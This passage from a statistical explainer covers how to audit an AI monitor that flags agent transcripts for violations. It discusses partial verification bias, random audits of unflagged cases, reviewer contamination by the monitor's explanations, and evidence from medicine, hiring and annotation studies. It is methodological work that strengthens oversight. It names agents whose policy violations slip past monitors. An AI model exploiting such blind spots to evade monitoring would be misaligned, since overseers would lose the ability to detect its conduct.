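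The audit found only 8 missed violations, and another sample of the same size could easily have found 5 or 12. The usual 95% interval for 8 in 2,000 is 0.17% to 0.79%, or about 170 to 775 missed violations in total. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 78% based on the uncertainty in the audit count alone. Even the top of that range is well below the 98% the company previously believed.

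The result changes if the company uses its original review, in which reviewers had read the monitor's explanations and confirmed 978 flags. Estimated recall is then 978 of 1,372, or 71%. The estimate is 11 points higher because the 396 clean transcripts that reviewers wrongly confirmed now count as violations the monitor caught. The correction accounts for selection but treats every verdict as correct, so it cannot remove contamination.

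### Too few finds

Because violations are rare among unflagged cases, the estimate of recall can depend on a few transcripts. Cronin and Vickers vary their 500-patient example to show that one patient can change corrected recall by ten points or more. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, corrected recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none 100%.

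Cronin and Vickers discuss a published study with the same fragility. It evaluated a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, and 122 of the 435 women had the definitive examination. Because none of these examinations found a case the test had missed, the study reported a corrected recall of 100%, with no confidence interval. Finding one missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

They also simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of them ill, and a test with a known accuracy of 0.75. Accuracy here means the area under the curve, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then hid most of the diagnoses, as a screening programme would. Patients with higher scores were more likely to have a known diagnosis, but even in the top tenth only about a third had one. Among patients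 with below-median scores, only about 2% did. Over five runs, the number of missed cases among those few ranged from 0 to 4, and the corrected accuracy ranged from 0.550, which would make the test seem nearly worthless, to 0.852, which would make it seem very good.

Over 2,000 runs, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so the method is right on average. But the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers estimated that the study of 5,000 was about as precise as one of 100 patients with full diagnoses.

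Checking more cases helps only if it finds more misses. When Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of patients but assigned almost none of the extra checks to low scorers, the intervals' coverage was even lower, at 67%. An evaluator who reports reviewing thousands of cases should therefore also report how many missed violations those reviews found.

An audit that finds no violations doesn't prove perfect recall. Suppose the company's 2,000 audited transcripts had all been clean. If 0.15% of unflagged transcripts were violations, a sample of 2,000 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. So the audit can't rule out a rate of 0.15% at 95% confidence, and 0.15% of the 98,410 unflagged transcripts is about 148 missed violations. (Dividing three by the sample size gives about the same upper limit on the rate.) The company could claim only that its recall is at least 80%.

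*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* gives an exact formula for audits that find no violations. The formula uses the stricter convention of allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval. By this formula, the company could have missed up to 179 violations, which means recall is at least 77%.

A random audit is of little use for very rare events. Anthropic's filter removed about 472 million transcripts before Claude read any. If people read a random 2,000 of those and found no incidents, the result would be compatible with up to about 700,000 missed incidents. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 14 million transcripts and still find none.

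### False finds

Reviewers' errors in the audit can also make the monitor look much worse than it is. Suppose the reviewers catch all 8 violations in the sample but also mistake 1% of the 1,992 clean transcripts for violations. That adds about 20 false finds, so they report 28 violations instead of 8. Scaling up from 28 gives an estimate of 1,378 missed violations, which lowers the monitor's estimated recall from 60% to 30%.

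The cause is the same imbalance that produced so many false flags. When violations make up 0.4% of a group, a reviewer who mistakes 1% of the other cases for violations will report more false violations than real ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content as violating will roughly double the measured rate.

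One remedy is to subtract the expected false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for screening tests, subtracts the reviewers' false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the share of real violations they catch minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the measured rate is 1.4%, and (1.4% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) gives 0.40%, the true rate. But the company has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it assumed 0.8%, it would estimate recall at 50%, and if it assumed 1.2%, it would estimate 75%. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes thousands of transcripts known to be clean.

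Reviewing the finds a second time is usually easier. The company sends all 28 to two experienced investigators who haven't seen the original reviewers' notes. They examine each one thoroughly and settle any disagreement. This adds 28 transcripts to a workload of 2,000. If the investigators dismiss 18 of the 20 false finds and keep the 8 real ones, 10 finds remain and estimated recall is 55%, only five points too low.

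Pinterest does something similar when a measured rate jumps unexpectedly. Before treating the jump as real, it labels the same items again and has policy experts judge the ones that contributed most to it. The experts typically find that the false alarms are material that comes close to violating the policy. Second-stage reviewers should expect borderline cases too, and they need a written rule for deciding them.

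Adjudicating finds cannot recover violations that the first reviewers overlooked, so an audit that skims will still overstate recall.

### How many cases to draw, and which

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many misses the audit finds, so narrowing it requires more reading. If the company read 8,000 transcripts instead of 2,000, it would expect to find about 32 misses, and the interval for recall would shrink to about half its width, roughly 52% to 69%. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed violations to measure a scanner's recall to within 8.5 points, but could not find that many even after favouring flagged transcripts.

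*Design-Based Validation Method* turns this into a planning procedure. The evaluator guesses how common misses are, calculates how wide the interval would be for several audit sizes, and picks the smallest audit that makes the interval narrow enough. The guess can come from the algorithm's own probability scores, because a bad guess only makes the audit too small or too large, and the audit's verdicts still determine the estimate.

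The paper tests the approach on an algorithm that searches medical records for breast cancer recurrences. Four of its researchers had read the records of all 3,336 patients, so the algorithm's true recall was known. Over a three-year horizon, it was 63%, with about 40 recurrences missed. The researchers then simulated 500 audits, each using the known outcomes of only 125 randomly chosen unflagged patients. The recall estimates averaged 65.5%, close to the true value, but individual estimates ranged from 45% to 87%, because an audit of that size catches only about two of the 40 missed recurrences. This is the instability that Cronin and Vickers warned about, shown here with data from real patients.

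**A simple random sample** is the easiest design to defend. If it is drawn from all transcripts, flagged or not, no correction is necessary, but it wastes effort. A random 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts would contain about 20 violations, 12 of which the monitor had flagged, and the interval for the share of violations flagged would run from 36% to 81%. Reviewing every flagged transcript and auditing 2,000 unflagged ones narrows that interval to between 44% and 78%.

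**Stratified sampling** groups the unflagged transcripts by the AI's score and samples each group separately. Most monitors flag transcripts that score above a threshold, and those just below it probably contain more violations than those near zero. Suppose 8,410 unflagged transcripts score fairly high and contain 300 of the 400 missed violations, while the other 90,000 contain 100. If the company reads 1,000 from each group and scales up each group's results separately, the standard error of its estimate of missed violations is about 105, compared with about 139 for a simple random sample of 2,000.

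That is a real saving, but the invented score is unusually informative. In the simulations in *Design-Based Validation Method*, using the risk score to choose which cases to audit narrowed the intervals by about 4%, even when the score predicted the misses well. In the breast cancer data, it helped at one time horizon but not at the other two. The low-scoring group limits the gain because it is so large that each violation found there represents 90 others.

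An audit needs to include cases that the monitor rated clean with high confidence. If the company reads only near-misses, it will miss any violations among those cases, and those violations may matter most.

**Inverse probability weighting** works with any mixture of sampling rates. It weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection. An audited transcript had a 1 in 49.2 chance of selection, so it counts 49.2 times, and 8 finds give an estimate of 394. For a simple design, this is equivalent to the Begg and Greenes correction. Mohl and colleagues used such weights.

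The weights are trustworthy if the evaluator set the selection chances. Otherwise, someone has to estimate those chances. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study protocol for an AI that reads prostate scans, plans to weight patients by their estimated chance of having a biopsy, because doctors order biopsies at different rates depending on the radiologist's score. This will work to the extent that the recorded scores explain who had a biopsy.

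**Multiple imputation** uses a statistical model to predict each unchecked case's verdict from everything on record about it. The analyst fills in the missing verdicts many times, with some randomness to reflect uncertainty about the predictions, and averages the estimates from the completed datasets. The method is useful when the checking is already done and people chose cases for several recorded reasons. For researchers who plan to use it, de Groot and colleagues advise collecting as much information as possible about anything that might have influenced who got checked. Imputation adds little for a company that ran a proper lottery, and it cannot make up for having found only two misses.

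**Prediction-powered inference** starts from the AI's judgment on every case and uses the human sample to correct it. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2023, and papers on AI judges such as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) now cite it. The estimated number of violations is the AI's total plus the average human correction scaled up to all cases. In the running example, the monitor's total is 1,590. Careful review of the flags removes 990 and the audit adds 394, which gives an estimate of 994.

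With yes-or-no flags, the method again matches Begg and Greenes. It does better when the AI gives every case a probability. If the probabilities track the truth, the gaps between them and the human verdicts vary less than the verdicts themselves, so fewer verdicts are needed. Poor probabilities widen the interval, but the estimate is still sound because the correction comes from a random sample of human verdicts.

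*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI and human labels so that fewer human labels are needed. In a test that estimated what share of news headlines were misinformation, the method used three inexpensive language models and needed 616 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the best competing method. The interval is "anytime-valid", which means that auditors can check it as they go and stop once it is narrow enough, whereas doing this with an ordinary interval undermines its guarantee. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and the saving may be much smaller where only one case in 250 is a violation.

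### Audits in regular use

Pinterest has run random audits daily for more than a year to measure what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks a given policy. User reports can't measure this, since many people never report the violating content they see and some went looking for it.

Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. It then weights the sampled items so that one with twice the chance of selection counts half as much. The system never uses the score to decide whether an item violates policy. Every item has some chance of selection, including new ones that have no score yet. Dobi and colleagues report that, at the same labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

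The system still works well with a bad score. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, though the intervals widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score is more dangerous. In the simulation, weighting by the score itself narrowed the interval by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself did. With such extreme weights, the sample rarely includes a violation with a low score, and when it does, that one violation dominates the estimate.

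Pinterest uses a language model for most of its verdicts, which makes 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day affordable. People label a random part of the same sample to measure the model's errors. Without this check, the company would be relying on one AI's unexamined judgment to find out what another had missed. A company that monitors agents could use the same design to estimate the total number of violations, which it needs to calculate recall, the share of violations its monitor catches.

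Litigation has an older version of the audit. When a company must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit, its lawyers often use software to sort a collection too large to read. Before they declare the search complete, they may draw a random sample of the documents that the software classified as irrelevant and check what share is actually relevant, which they call the elusion rate.

An elusion rate can be misleading by itself. In the running example it is only 0.4%, even though the monitor missed 40% of the violations. The rate is low because there are so many unflagged transcripts, and almost all of them would have been clean however well the monitor performed. Anyone who reports an elusion rate should also give the number of unflagged transcripts and the number of violations caught, so that readers can work out recall.

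### Cases checked for reasons nobody recorded

Most organisations already have some verdicts on unflagged cases, because employees occasionally open a transcript when something seems off. Using these verdicts would be more convenient than drawing cases at random.

Suppose employees have opened 2,000 unflagged transcripts on a hunch and found 100 violations, where a random 2,000 would have contained 8. If the company uses the Begg and Greenes correction anyway, it applies the 5% violation rate to all 98,410 unflagged transcripts and concludes that the monitor missed 4,920 violations, for a recall of 11%. If it doesn't scale up, it counts only the 100 misses it found and gets a recall of 86%. The true recall is 60%, but the company can't tell from the verdicts where between 11% and 86% it lies.

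Researchers call this the selective labels problem. People's choices determine which cases have a known outcome, and those choices depend partly on reasons that the data don't contain. If the employees had written down why they opened each transcript, the company could have compared similar transcripts. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test from the data whether the recorded reasons are complete, because the test would need the missing information.

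A set of heart scans shows how much can depend on checking the cases that were not flagged. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) analyses data on 2,688 patients who had a scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 went on to have the definitive test, an invasive X-ray of the arteries. Of these, 427 had abnormal scans and 44 had normal ones, and 5 of the 44 had the disease.

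| Analysis | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% | 45.7% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% | 45.7% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% | 45.7% |
| Model that allows for unrecorded reasons | 71.2% | 64.4% | 65.5% |

The two standard corrections agree closely, but both assume that the scan result alone determined who had the definitive test. The last row drops that assumption and lets a patient's chance of having the test depend on whether the patient was actually ill, as it would if doctors noticed symptoms that nobody recorded. Recall then falls by another ten points, and precision, which was protected when the flag alone decided who had the test, changes by twenty. The last row isn't necessarily right, because its model makes its own assumptions about how illness affects referral.

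*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends one partial remedy, which is to report a range based on assumptions people can defend. If the company assumes that unopened transcripts are no more likely to contain a violation than those its employees picked, the range is the 11% to 86% above. Reporting this range is honest, but it doesn't much help anyone decide whether to rely on the monitor.

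Differences in how many cases reviewers check can narrow the range. According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to avoid filling in every missing outcome. Suppose the company assigns unflagged transcripts to employees at random, and one employee opens 40% of hers while another opens 5% of his. Their piles are alike on average, so what she finds gives some indication of what he left unopened.

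The two employees' reviews provide no information about transcripts that neither would open. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about cases that people always judge the same way: these cases never receive a label, so nobody can assess how accurate either people or machines are on them. If everyone at the company considers routine data-cleaning jobs harmless, no one will open those transcripts, and reweighting the reviewed cases can't make up for having none of that kind.

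In some fields, the missing outcomes can't be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* concerns predictions of whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the expectation was right. The paper relies instead on experts' guesses about what would have happened. A company with stored transcripts, by contrast, can open any of them, and choosing them at random keeps hunches from affecting which ones it reads.

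Random sampling protects the estimate of recall only if reviewers finish every case they draw. In one set of simulations in *Design-Based Validation Method*, real cases had slightly higher odds of review than others (1.2 to 1), which lowered estimated recall and made the confidence intervals less reliable. In an audit of transcripts, the most likely source of this bias is length. If reviewers give up on the 20 longest of the 2,000 transcripts and the company drops them without saying so, the full sample could have contained anywhere from 8 violations to 28, and the estimate of recall could be anywhere from 60% down to 30%.

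## How much reviewers are swayed by knowing the AI's answer

The company's 61.5% confirmation rate depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers who see the monitor's explanations confirm 40% of its false flags. If they had confirmed none, the rate would have been 36.6%, close to the true precision of 37.7%. If they had confirmed 70%, it would have been 80.2%. The company can't learn from a random audit of unflagged transcripts what share of false flags its reviewers confirm.

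Psychologists who validate hiring tests, medical researchers and, more recently, people who study AI-assisted labelling have tried to measure how much knowing an answer changes someone's verdict on it. Their results range from no clear effect in some large comparisons to an effect in one experiment that was big enough to make a mediocre AI system look good.

### Hiring tests

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. In *Performance Assessment for the Workplace*, the National Research Council (1991) used the idea to remind readers that anything an employer can record, such as a training grade or a supervisor's rating, only approximates that goal.

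The council, citing Brogden and Taylor, explains that the approximation does the most damage when its errors are correlated with test scores. A supervisor who rates people carelessly makes random errors, which usually make a good test look weaker than it is. But if the supervisor bases the ratings partly on test scores, even a worthless test will seem to predict performance.

The council also quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's warning that a flawed criterion can favor one test over another. The same problem arises when choosing between monitors. Suppose the company tries a second monitor that flags the same 600 violations as the first but a different set of 990 clean transcripts, so the two are equally accurate. When the company scores both against the 978 violations its reviewers have confirmed, the old monitor gets a precision of 61.5% and the new one gets 36.6%, because all 396 mistaken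 confirmations match the old monitor's flags. The company would keep the old monitor, believing the comparison was fair.

Evidence that this happens to hiring tests is limited compared with the theory. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) examined the supervisors' ratings that tests were checked against in a real validation study. Supervisors who expected a new employee to be well qualified tended to give higher ratings after one month, but the correlation was no longer significant after five months. Controlling statistically for supervisors' expectations and other possible biases, such as how much they liked the employee, substantially lowered the tests' estimated validity.

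The study measured supervisors' expectations but did not manipulate them. Some of those expectations were presumably right, so controlling for them may have removed some validity along with the bias. Still, the change between one month and five suggests that a prior impression matters less once people have gathered plenty of their own evidence. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a long transcript is more like a supervisor at one month than at five.

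Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) offer a broader but less direct test in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*. They collected 366 validity coefficients from 99 articles. A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their performance, so 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was lowest, at 0.26, where employers had used the scores to hire people. It was 0.30 where they had tested applicants but ignored the results, and 0.34 where they had tested existing staff. If supervisors' knowledge of scores often inflated the coefficients, the average should have been highest where employers had hired on the scores, because supervisors there had the best chance of learning them.

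This pattern does not rule out contamination. Schmitt and colleagues explain it by noting that hiring by test score removes most of the low scorers, and the narrower range of scores lowers the correlation. That drop could hide a moderate inflation of the correlation from contamination. Schmitt and colleagues also grouped the studies by how employers had used the test, which is only a rough guide to what the supervisors knew.

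Contamination is especially plausible for assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated management tasks while observers rate them. The average validity of assessment centres was 0.41 across 21 coefficients, compared with 0.28 overall. Fifteen of the 21 came from studies of managers, and the most common criterion for managers was a change in status, such as a promotion. The executives who decide on promotions may well have read the assessment reports.

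In its Management Progress Study, which began in 1956, AT&T put young managers through an assessment centre and withheld the results from their superiors, so the results could not influence promotions. The assessments still predicted who would advance. Assessment centres therefore have some real validity, although one uncontaminated study can't show how much contamination inflates the measured validity in other studies.

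### Medical tests

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe two forms of contamination. One, diagnostic review bias, arises when the person reading the reference test knows the result of the test under study. A positive result may lead that person to search harder for signs of disease. Their example is a study that compared Doppler ultrasound for blood clots with venography, an X-ray of the veins, and gave no indication that anyone had read the venograms without knowing the Doppler results.

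Incorporation bias arises when the test result is itself part of the reference verdict. One study of children with shunts, which drain fluid from the brain, asked how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty shunt. Its reference verdict was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same scans. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable, since no independent standard existed, but it probably made the scans look more sensitive than they are. A company would introduce the same bias if it counted a violation as confirmed whenever an incident report existed, and staff wrote the reports from the monitor's flags.

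Two studies have tried to measure how much these flaws matter. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 218 evaluations of tests and compared those that had a given flaw with those that did not. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) made the same comparison across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses that Lijmer and colleagues had not used.

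Both measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds among healthy people. The monitor in the running example has an odds ratio of about 149, because it flags 600 violations for every 400 it misses and 990 clean transcripts for every 98,010 it doesn't flag. The table shows how many times higher the odds ratio was in studies with each flaw than in studies without it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means the flaw made no difference on average.

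| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers knew results they should not have known | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Test result formed part of the reference verdict | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Known patients compared with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |

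The first two rows concern contamination, and the effects are small. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an odds ratio of 36. Multiplying that by 1.3 is equivalent to raising the sensitivity to 84% with the specificity unchanged. Lijmer's interval only just reaches 1, but both of Rutjes's extend well below it, so her data are compatible with no inflation.

Neither study is a strong test. Of Rutjes's 487 studies, 216 did not report whether anyone was blinded, and only 24 had incorporated the test result into the reference verdict. Her category for incomplete blinding also includes studies in which the people reading the new test knew the reference verdict, which is a different problem. A bias that raises sensitivity while lowering specificity can also leave the odds ratio nearly unchanged. Rutjes and colleagues warn against ignoring a design flaw just because their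 model found no average effect.

Reviews of the wider literature have not settled the question. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) found limited evidence on review bias and none on incorporation bias. A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, includes neither in its list of biases with consistent evidence. The advice to blind the readers of a reference test is sound, but it rests more on reasoning than on measured effects.

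The medical figures suggest that the running example's 40% acceptance rate for false flags may be too high. Suppose someone has found all 400 missed violations, so the only errors are in the reviewers' verdicts on flags. If reviewers accept 40% of false flags, the monitor's odds ratio measured against their verdicts is about 392, or 2.6 times its true value. The ratio would be only 1.3 times its true value if reviewers accepted about 12% of false flags, which gives a confirmation rate of 44%. Even the top of Lijmer's interval, 1.9, corresponds to accepting 27% of false flags and a confirmation rate of 54%.

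The average effect found in medical studies may not carry over to AI monitoring. Some reference tests, such as a laboratory culture, leave little to the judgment of the person reading the result. A reviewer deciding whether an agent's conduct was suspicious has much more room for interpretation, and has usually just read an argument for one answer.

### Labels written with AI suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task much closer to AI monitoring. They recruited 410 annotators online (350 according to their conference abstract) to label excerpts from recorded group conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed community resources and COVID-19 vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted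 if at least three chose it.

One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown either as a list of "suggested tags", as a list of "suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the screen. A fifth group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Everyone who saw suggestions was free to disagree with them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of flags and true cases. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The monitor in the running example has an F1 of 1,200 / (1,590 + 1,000), or 0.46.

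| Model scored | Against labels from people working alone | Against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' suggestions were the same in both columns. Only the labels that served as the truth had changed. (The company in the running example would see a similar jump, from 0.46 to 0.76, though part of that comes from violations nobody found.)

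The group that worked alone agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them. Agreement stayed within that range when people were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The format affected how often annotators were unanimous. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

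If we treat the majority verdict of people working alone as the truth, these figures imply that 60 of every 100 suggestions were wrong. Annotators who saw the suggestions accepted at least 81, and at most 40 of those can have been right, so they accepted at least 41 of the 60 wrong ones, or 68%. At that rate, the company's reviewers would have confirmed 79% of the monitor's flags.

People who saw suggestions showed none of the usual signs of careless work. They spent longer on each excerpt, averaging 66 to 91 seconds compared with 54 for those who saw none, although they also had an extra question to answer. They failed the basic comprehension checks no more often than the others and felt more confident in their answers.

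High agreement between reviewers would not have been good evidence that the labels were reliable either, although researchers usually treat it that way. Five people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree for that reason alone.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. People working alone assigned the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions listed beside the text, they assigned it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department might plan a different campaign depending on which set of labels it used.

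The 68% figure may not hold for a company's reviewers. The labels were subjective, and even people working alone showed only low or moderate agreement on most of them. The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge and little reason to dispute a plausible suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts might resist suggestions more.

The 0.47 may also be too low. When annotators working alone miss a label that applies, a model that correctly applies it is marked wrong. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of people working alone. The two models may misapply the labels in the same way, or both may have correctly applied labels the crowd missed. Seeing the suggestions changed the verdicts a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much of the change was for the worse.

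### When the AI is known to be wrong

Measuring how often people accept wrong answers requires cases with an established answer. Dratsch and colleagues used such cases in the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with help from a purported AI system. The system suggested the wrong grade for 12 of the mammograms.

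| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still misgraded about 55% of the mammograms, and the inexperienced ones about 80%. These figures are upper limits, and the true rates of influence are lower, because radiologists also make mistakes without prompting. Even when the suggestion was right, each group misgraded nearly a fifth of the mammograms.

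In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI classifier, 28 days apart. In the AI session, the students recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's answer with a confidence figure and a heat map, and then gave a final diagnosis. Recording the first diagnosis makes it possible to separate the AI's influence from ordinary error. Baltay and colleagues chose the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on 15 of the 50, according to the labels in the public repository that supplied them.

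When the classifier was wrong, the students' final answers agreed with it 52% of the time. This figure overstates how much the classifier swayed them, because most of the students who agreed with it had made the same mistake before they saw its answer. Of about 400 wrong answers that matched the classifier's, at most 59 came from students who had been right and then changed their minds.

Likewise, a reviewer who confirms a false flag may have been swayed by it, or may have misjudged the transcript in the same way the monitor did. The false-flag acceptance rate, *f*, includes both kinds of error, and hiding the flag will remove only the first.

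The students could also tell, to some extent, when the classifier was right. The reported percentages imply that when they had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer about 27% of the time if it was right and about 14% if it was wrong. These rates probably understate the influence of an ordinary flag, because the students had already committed to an answer, while a reviewer who reads the flag first has no earlier judgment to defend.

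How much the classifier seemed to help students depended on who had graded the X-rays. The students' accuracy against the repository's labels rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the classifier. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the X-rays without seeing those labels or the classifier's predictions. The panel graded 23 of the 50 X-rays as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

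The benefit shrank mostly because the 23 doubtful X-rays were left out, rather than because the repository's labels were corrected. On the remaining 27, the gain was small and non-significant even when measured against the repository's own labels. On the doubtful X-rays, 116 changes of mind were towards the repository's label and 26 were away from it.

The classifier was trained on other X-rays with labels from the same repository. Where the experts could not settle on an answer, it moved the students' answers towards the repository's conventions, which counted as an improvement in the scoring. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 X-rays, the benefit disappeared if they treated the doubtful ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they treated them as arthritic.

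The panel is not a reliable guide to the truth either. Before its members discussed the cases, their agreement on the five-grade scale was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the study can't establish which set of labels is better, but it does show how an AI and its reference verdicts can agree because they have a common source. A company runs this risk if it trains a monitor on its reviewers' past decisions and then asks the same reviewers whether the monitor is right.

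### When the flag is right and the reviewer would have missed it

A change of verdict after seeing the AI's answer can be a correction as well as a distortion. A monitor is meant to draw attention to problems that people would overlook. If a reviewer reads a long transcript, finds nothing wrong, and then recognises a real violation once the flag points to it, the second verdict is better. Treating every change of verdict as contamination would penalise a monitor for catching problems its reviewers missed.

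*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same 142 consultations. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. A busy clinician could easily sign such a note because nothing in it looks odd, but someone who has been told about the error can confirm it by comparing the note with the transcript.

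Unaided clinicians may miss many errors in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who all worked for the company whose product they were evaluating. In that preprint, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while a calibrated AI reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the AI reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, and a study that treated their verdicts as the truth would have counted most of the AI reviewer's correct flags as false alarms.

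The two percentages don't establish that the AI reviewer was right. It may have found real errors that the clinicians overlooked, or it may have objected to things they had seen and considered acceptable. Fox and colleagues measured how much such differences in standards can matter. They had one AI model check 1,295 suspected errors twice, using the same notes and transcripts. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any it defensibly could, and 79.0% when given lenient instructions. A fourfold gap between two reviewers could therefore come entirely from different standards.

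Showing clinicians the extra flags and asking whether they agree may not settle whether the flags are correct, as Fox and colleagues' own check illustrates. They gave two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the paper, a total of 46 errors that AI models had proposed. A strict AI panel had upheld 33 and rejected 13. The clinicians, who did not know which were which, accepted 32 of the 33 and all 13 that the panel had rejected.

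Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that their panel was too strict. That is plausible, because they drew the 13 from rejected errors that the panel had rated important. But they concede they can't rule out "simple acquiescence to a flag". The clinicians didn't know the panel's decision, but they did know that every item was a suspected error. With one rejection in 46, we can't tell whether the two clinicians recognized real errors or just agreed with the flags.

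The running example shows how learning and persuasion combine in a confirmation rate. Suppose the company has reviewers read all 1,590 flagged transcripts without knowing that the monitor flagged them. With nothing to direct their attention, they recognise only 70% of the 600 violations and mistake 2% of the 990 clean transcripts for violations.

| | Violations confirmed | Clean transcripts confirmed | Confirmation rate |
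|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't see the flag | 420 | 20 | 27.7% |
| Reviewers see the flag and explanation | 582 | 396 | 61.5% |
| Perfect review | 600 | 0 | 37.7% |

Showing the flag adds 538 confirmations, of which 162 are real violations that the reviewers would have missed and 376 are mistakes. The company sees only the total. If it attributes the whole increase to persuasion and relies on the blind verdicts, it understates the monitor's precision by ten points and dismisses the 162 real violations. If it attributes the increase to learning, it overstates precision by 24 points and may wrongly accuse 376 agents or their operators. To tell the real violations from the mistakes, it needs some transcripts whose correct answers it already knows.

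The division will also depend on how easily the reviewer can check the flag. If the flag is for a physical examination during a telephone call, the reviewer can check it in a minute, and one who does so and agrees has probably learned something. There is no such test for whether an agent's reasoning is evasive. In Schroeder's experiment, GPT-4's F1 score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 whether or not the annotators had seen its suggestions. For the vaguer "Health Education & Support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 when they had seen them.

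## Measuring and removing the flag's influence on reviewers

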